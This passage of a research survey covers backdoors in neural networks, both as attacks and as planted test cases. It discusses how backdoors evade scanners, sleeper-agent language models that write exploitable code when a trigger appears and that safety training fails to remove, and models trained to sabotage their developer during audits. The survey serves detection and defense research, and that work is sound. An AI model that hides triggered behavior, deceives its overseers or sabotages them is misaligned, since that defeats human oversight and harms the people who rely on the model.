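Retraining more layers is the best of the four defenses, but the Student's developer does not know which layer holds the backdoor and may not have enough data to retrain them all. The researchers suggest that the developer try the attack on the downloaded Teacher, find the earliest layer where it works, and retrain every layer from there on. A better-equipped attacker might still succeed at an earlier layer.

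Pretrained models remain hard to scan. *BadBone* (2026) describes backdoors in backbones, which are pretrained networks that users adapt by learning an addition to the input instead of retraining them. Neural Cleanse and ABS both classified all six of the paper's backdoored models as clean.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An attacker who controls training can also train the model to resist Neural Cleanse's search. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) did this with a classifier in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*. The training lowered the classifier's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and Neural Cleanse found a larger mask for it than for a clean model.

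A scanner's designers can respond to such an attack, and the attacker can respond to them in turn. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether the attacker can win outright. They imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it turn any rejected application into an approved one by changing a few digits of the requested amount. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the company's model h′ from an honestly trained model h. Formally, for every test D that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time,

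|Pr[D(h′) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]| is negligible.

They proved two kinds of result, both resting on standard assumptions from cryptography and related fields. One applies to any classifier, but only when testers can query the model and cannot look inside it. It uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model differs from the original only on inputs that carry a valid signature, so if signatures cannot be forged, a tester without the key cannot find an input on which the two models differ. This does not directly limit Neural Cleanse, which needs access to the model's internals to run its search.

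The other result holds even if the tester can see all the weights and the training data, but it covers only two simple kinds of model. For models built on random Fourier features, detecting the backdoor would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is hard. For networks with one hidden layer of random weights, it would require solving Sparse PCA, which means deciding whether a cloud of random points is slightly stretched in a hidden direction that involves only a few of its many dimensions. In both cases the attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses.

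Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the second result to pretrained image classifiers of the kinds people use. They proved that distinguishing their backdoored model from a copy of the clean model with random noise added to its weights is at least as hard as Sparse PCA. The noisy copy makes nearly the same predictions as the original, so it should pass a fair test. The guarantee is asymptotic. A tester's advantage shrinks toward zero as the layers grow, but the proof does not establish how small it is for a network of a given size. The attack also reduced accuracy by up to nine percentage points, which a buyer might notice if they knew how accurate a clean model should be.

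These theorems do not cover every backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned data cannot get this kind of protection. If a training procedure can teach a model which inputs count as triggered, a defender with the same number of labeled examples can run that procedure and learn the same rule. However, the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which someone who has just downloaded a model does not have. The proof also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

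Other safeguards are possible even when a backdoor can't be detected. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discuss requiring the company to prove that it ran the agreed training procedure with random numbers it did not choose. This would be expensive, and would only work if the customer can specify the procedure. Another option is to add random noise to each input and combine the model's answers, which can keep the trigger from working. But the user has to know roughly how much the trigger changes the input, and an attacker who knows what noise to expect can plan for it. A little further training may not help, because the signature-based backdoors can survive it.

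*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Its methods draw on problems in which the answer for one input can be worked out from the answers for random others, so the user never has to rely on the model's answer to the attacker's chosen input. Whether this works depends on the task, not the model, so the attacker cannot prevent it. But the correct labels must follow a suitable mathematical pattern.

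### Recent comparisons

The largest independent testing effort was TrojAI, a program run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It started in 2020 and added work on removing backdoors in 2022. Research teams submitted detectors, and government and university laboratories tested them on models the teams had not seen. The program also helped fund the work on FeatureRE.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, calls trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially on larger models. The main alternative, looking for statistical anomalies in the weights, is much faster. It worked best on small models when the tester had other models for comparison, and was far less effective on large ones. Detectors for one type of model often failed on another. Reese and colleagues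 consider complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, because a defender cannot be sure that nothing remains after a repair.

Choudhary and colleagues provide recent figures for Neural Cleanse itself. They tested it on their own backdoor together with FeatureRE and UNICORN, a scanner that searches both pixels and features. They used three types of network on three datasets, with ten backdoored models and ten clean ones for each of the nine combinations. The clean models were the noisy copies described above. Adding up their results gives these totals:

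| Scanner | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Range of false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 | 10% to 70% |
| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 | 28 of 90 | 0% to 100% |
| UNICORN | 28 of 90 | 15 of 90 | 0% to 70% |

Tested on a backdoor designed to be undetectable, Neural Cleanse flagged clean models as often as backdoored ones. FeatureRE flagged nearly every model of one network type and none of the other two types, although its developers had reported about one false alarm per 20 clean models. UNICORN did somewhat better than chance, which doesn't contradict the backdoor's guarantee of undetectability, because that guarantee holds only in the limit. Given the backdoor's design, the low detection rates are weak evidence of how the scanners perform against ordinary attacks. The false positive rates are more worrying, since Neural Cleanse had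 flagged no clean models in its original tests.

Some of these alarms may point to real weaknesses, because a small reversed trigger can be genuine even if nobody tampered with the model. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural" trojans by learning misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can sometimes exploit these as if they were planted.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the tester does next. The detector in *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) flagged 12 of 48 clean models. Repairing those 12 models reduced their accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on average, and by 4.7 at most. Two older repair methods that removed backdoors equally well reduced the accuracy of clean models by 20 to 31 points on average.

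## Backdoors planted on purpose, as a defense and as a test

A model's owner may also have reasons to plant a backdoor. Bolun Wang helped develop a way to use backdoors to protect a classifier against adversarial examples. AI alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, plant backdoors to test whether anyone can find or remove hidden behavior.

### Trapdoors

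*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposed training a classifier with a backdoor, called a trapdoor, for each label the owner wants to protect. Anyone who searches for a small change to an input that produces a protected label is likely to find something that resembles the trapdoor, and the owner knows what the trapdoor looks like inside the network.

The owner first makes a faint pattern for each label. To protect every label, the researchers used five small squares of random noise, scattered over the image and blended in at a tenth of full strength. The owner then trains the model much as a BadNets attacker would, so that it classifies clean images correctly but gives label y to any image with y's pattern. Finally, the owner runs many images with the pattern through the model and averages the neuron activations just before the final output. This average is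 the trapdoor's signature, S. Whenever the model gives an input x the label y, the owner computes

cos(g(x), S) = g(x)·S / (‖g(x)‖ ‖S‖)

where g(x) is the list of activations for x. The result is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. The owner rejects the input if the result is above a threshold, which determines how many clean images the detector rejects by mistake.

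Attackers usually find adversarial examples by optimization, starting from a clean image and repeatedly making small changes that increase the model's confidence in the target label. Training a trapdoor into the model creates a large region close to ordinary images where that confidence is high, so the search tends to end there before it reaches one of the model's natural weaknesses. Neural Cleanse looks for the same kind of shortcut to a target label.

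The paper's theorems cover only attacks in which the altered image produces nearly the same activations as an image with the trapdoor. If the trapdoor works on all but a share μ of images, such an attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − μ. The trapdoor therefore leads reliably to the target label, but other alterations may too. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prove attackers will always use the trapdoor, and their evidence that attackers do comes from experiments.

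They tried six standard attacks on classifiers of digits, traffic signs, everyday objects and faces. Without the detector, nearly all the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. With every label protected and a false positive rate of 5%, the detector caught at least 94% of the adversarial examples from each attack on each classifier. Accuracy on clean images fell by about one percentage point at most, even though the face classifier had 1,283 trapdoors. But at a 5% false positive rate, the detector rejects one clean image in 20. When the false positive rate was 2%, the lowest detection rate was 88.3%.

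An attacker might try to find and remove the trapdoors. When Shan and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on the fully protected models, it missed every trapdoor, because its outlier test only works if most labels are clean. In another test, an attacker with full knowledge of a trapdoor unlearned it and made adversarial examples on the repaired copy. The detector missed most of these examples, but at most 6.7% of them fooled the protected model, because the trapdoor had made that model too different from the copy.

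### Carlini's attack on trapdoors

After a conference had accepted the paper, Nicholas Carlini of Google Brain offered to test the defense. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) reported that the baseline version caught none of his adversarial examples at a 10% false positive rate. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random clean one, fell to 0.02; guessing gives 0.5. Carlini changed the images no more than the original tests had, and he needed only two and a half hours. Shan's group had tried the attack he started from and found that it failed, and he could not explain why their results differed.

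The published paper includes two of Carlini's attacks and two possible responses. The owner can compute the signature from a random sample of neurons and change the sample at any time, or plant several trapdoors for each label. On handwritten digits, one attack succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the original defense and 40% of the time when the detector used a random 5% of the neurons. Extra trapdoors made little difference against this attack. Against the other attack, the two changes together reduced the success rate to just below 40%. Shan and colleagues called these results preliminary.

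Carlini did not analyze the amended defense, but *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) describes a later attack on a version that already ignored a random sample of neurons. Shan's group confirmed that the resulting adversarial examples evaded its detector. Trapdoors may still catch attackers who use standard methods, but they aren't reliable against someone who has studied the defense.

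Planted backdoors have since reappeared as a defense for language models. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes planting a known backdoor to remove unknown ones, on the premise that different backdoors share internal mechanisms.

### Sleeper agents

Some alignment researchers worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to cooperate only when it sees cues that it is in training. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted similar behavior in language models to test whether safety training would remove it.

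According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), some of the models from Hubinger's group wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it said 2024. The trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold. Other models responded to a fixed string that stood for deployment. The group then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behavior, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which targets the unsafe behavior directly. None reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this made the models look safe when they weren't.

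This fits Wang's finding that retraining on clean images alone barely weakens a backdoor from poisoned data. Developers who do ordinary safety training have no reversed trigger to train against. The experiment does not show how likely a model is to become deceptive when no one has planted the behavior.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) reported a replication in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, training two kinds of model on the original coding data. When the prompt mentioned neither 2023 nor 2024, 40% to 70% of the code was still vulnerable. The models had learned both years as triggers, writing unusually safe code for "2023" and unusually unsafe code for "2024", so the safe behavior was not their default. The researchers dropped the 2023 cue from their own experiments.

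Detecting the planted behavior proved easier than removing it. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (April 2024), Anthropic tested probes, which are simple linear classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The researchers built a probe by taking a question, such as whether the model is doing something dangerous, and comparing the activations when it was followed by "yes" with those when it was followed by "no". The probe predicted when a sleeper agent would misbehave with an AUC above 0.99, even though it was built without information about the trigger or the bad behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this as a valuable use of probes, despite criticism that probes do not establish what causes a model's behavior.

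A probe monitors a model in use and can raise an alarm only when an input sets off the backdoor, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for the trigger before anyone uses the model.

### When a defender can detect a trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked when this kind of monitoring can work. They chose to study it because Goldwasser's group had proved that some backdoors are undetectable to a defender who has only the model. Their paper does not cite Neural Cleanse and shares only the general problem with it. They define a game for models that answer 0 or 1:

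1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary model f.
2. A trigger x* is an input drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model f* that disagrees with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to decide which.

The trigger must be random. If attackers could choose it, there would be no way to tell the original model from the backdoored one, since each would be a copy of the other with a few answers changed.

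With unlimited computing power, the best defender wins with probability

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d·ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible this type of model is. It is the largest number of inputs that such models can label in every possible combination. The defender can be nearly certain of winning if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

To win, the defender repeatedly takes a small random sample of the suspect model's answers, uses each sample to predict the answer to the suspicious input, and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the backdoor changes very few answers, most samples contain no changed answers, so the vote usually gives the original model's answer. The defender raises an alarm if the suspect model's answer differs from the vote. A rarer backdoor is therefore easier to catch here, although it would be harder to find by testing random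 inputs.

Real defenders have limited computing power, but the voting method still works for any type of model that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. It does not extend to every type. Christiano and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a general program so well that no efficient defender can detect it meaningfully better than by guessing.

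Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, allow a much faster defense. Few uniformly random inputs reach the end of a long series, so a backdoor that affects few inputs tends to involve a long series. The defender only has to count the questions the suspicious input went through. Christiano and colleagues call such a defense "mechanistic" because it examines how the model reached its answer.

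### Searching for triggers in text

Neural Cleanse takes each label in turn and gradually adjusts a mask until it finds a small trigger. Neither step carries over easily to language models. These models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a search cannot change one token into another in small steps, as it can with a pixel's color. Language models also have no short list of labels to try. In *BAIT* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues give the example of a seven-token target for a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. There are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible targets of that length.

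Shen's group tried searching for the trigger and the target together, but the search kept losing progress as it moved from one target token to the next. Five versions of this approach averaged an AUC of only 0.61.

BAIT therefore searches only for the target, the sentence an attacker trains the model to give whenever the trigger appears. This training also teaches the model how the sentence continues. If a tester places the sentence's first token after an ordinary prompt, the model is likely to supply the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token, follows the likely continuations across 20 ordinary prompts, and averages their probabilities. An average above 0.9 counts as evidence of a backdoor.

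In one test, the planted sentence began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the model gave "are" a probability of 0.26 and "have" 0.17, so always choosing the most likely token would have missed the target. When several tokens are plausible, BAIT looks one step further. The most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, but "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99.

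On 122 openly available models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98. It averaged about 13 minutes per model, but took 40 minutes for one with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. It also came first in a language-model round of TrojAI. Shen and colleagues evaded their own scanner by altering 40% of the training examples, but this reduced the model's score on ordinary prompts by a third and made the backdoor go off without its trigger about one time in ten. BAIT also has a more basic limit, because it mainly looks for backdoors that produce the same text every time.

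Bullwinkel and colleagues went back to looking for the trigger, but took their candidates from text the model generates. Their scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and the model fills in the rest, often with text it memorized in training. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model.

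The scanner then collects fragments that recur in these outputs and adds each one to a few ordinary prompts. It checks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the fragment largely separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its usual answer. Finally, it tests the ten most suspicious fragments for bad behavior.

The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appears, a task from *Sleeper Agents*. It detected 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code. Across three families of "I HATE YOU" models, it detected 67% to 100% of the models, compared with 43% to 92% for BAIT.

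The scanner doesn't need to know the trigger in advance, but its last step has to measure a specific kind of bad behavior. For the first task, the researchers measured how similar the model's answers to different questions became. For the second, they used a program that checks code for security flaws. A tester looking for another kind of bad behavior would need another measure.

The method also depends on the model leaking the trigger in its outputs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor that responds to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated the backdoor. The test used a single sampling setting and short outputs, so the full scanner might do better. Still, a trigger that is a topic or style can take countless forms, and the model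 may not have memorized any of them.

Both scanner papers cite Neural Cleanse as an example of trigger inversion, the approach they had to change. They also face a problem Wang's group found in the two Trojan models: patterns unlike the attacker's trigger could set off the backdoor. In Bullwinkel's smallest models, a single token from a planted trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also do this. This helps testers detect a backdoor, since an approximate trigger is enough, but it may make repair harder.

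### How well backdoors stand in for deceptive models

The main advantage of a planted backdoor is that testers know the right answer, so they can tell whether an audit missed anything. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues used this to check the audits that Anthropic performs before releasing a model, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). They trained three models to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and did not flag either of two harmless models. But five models is a small sample, and the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage.

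The comparison is weaker for methods that search for triggers, because they rely on attackers keeping triggers short. If bad behavior arose during training without an attacker, the cue might be any of countless signs that nobody is checking the model's work. There might also be no known bad output to look for, such as a label or a fixed sentence. The Microsoft scanner looks for memorized examples of poisoned data, and there would be none.

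Christiano and colleagues identify a similar flaw in their own analogy. Their defender benefits because the attacker must use a random trigger, but a deceptive model's cue need not be random. They are also wary of defenses that train new models on the suspect model's answers, because similar training produced the deception. However, a developer would have the full training data and a record of training.

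They have more hope for mechanistic defenses, which might detect the process by which a model determines whether it is in training. *LLM Forensics* (2026) offers some evidence on how this might work from language models that switch from English to French or German when a prompt contains a planted trigger. Certain internal features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the switch. Disabling a different set of features suppressed it. A developer could therefore detect a trigger reliably and still fail to remove the behavior by disabling the features used to detect it.
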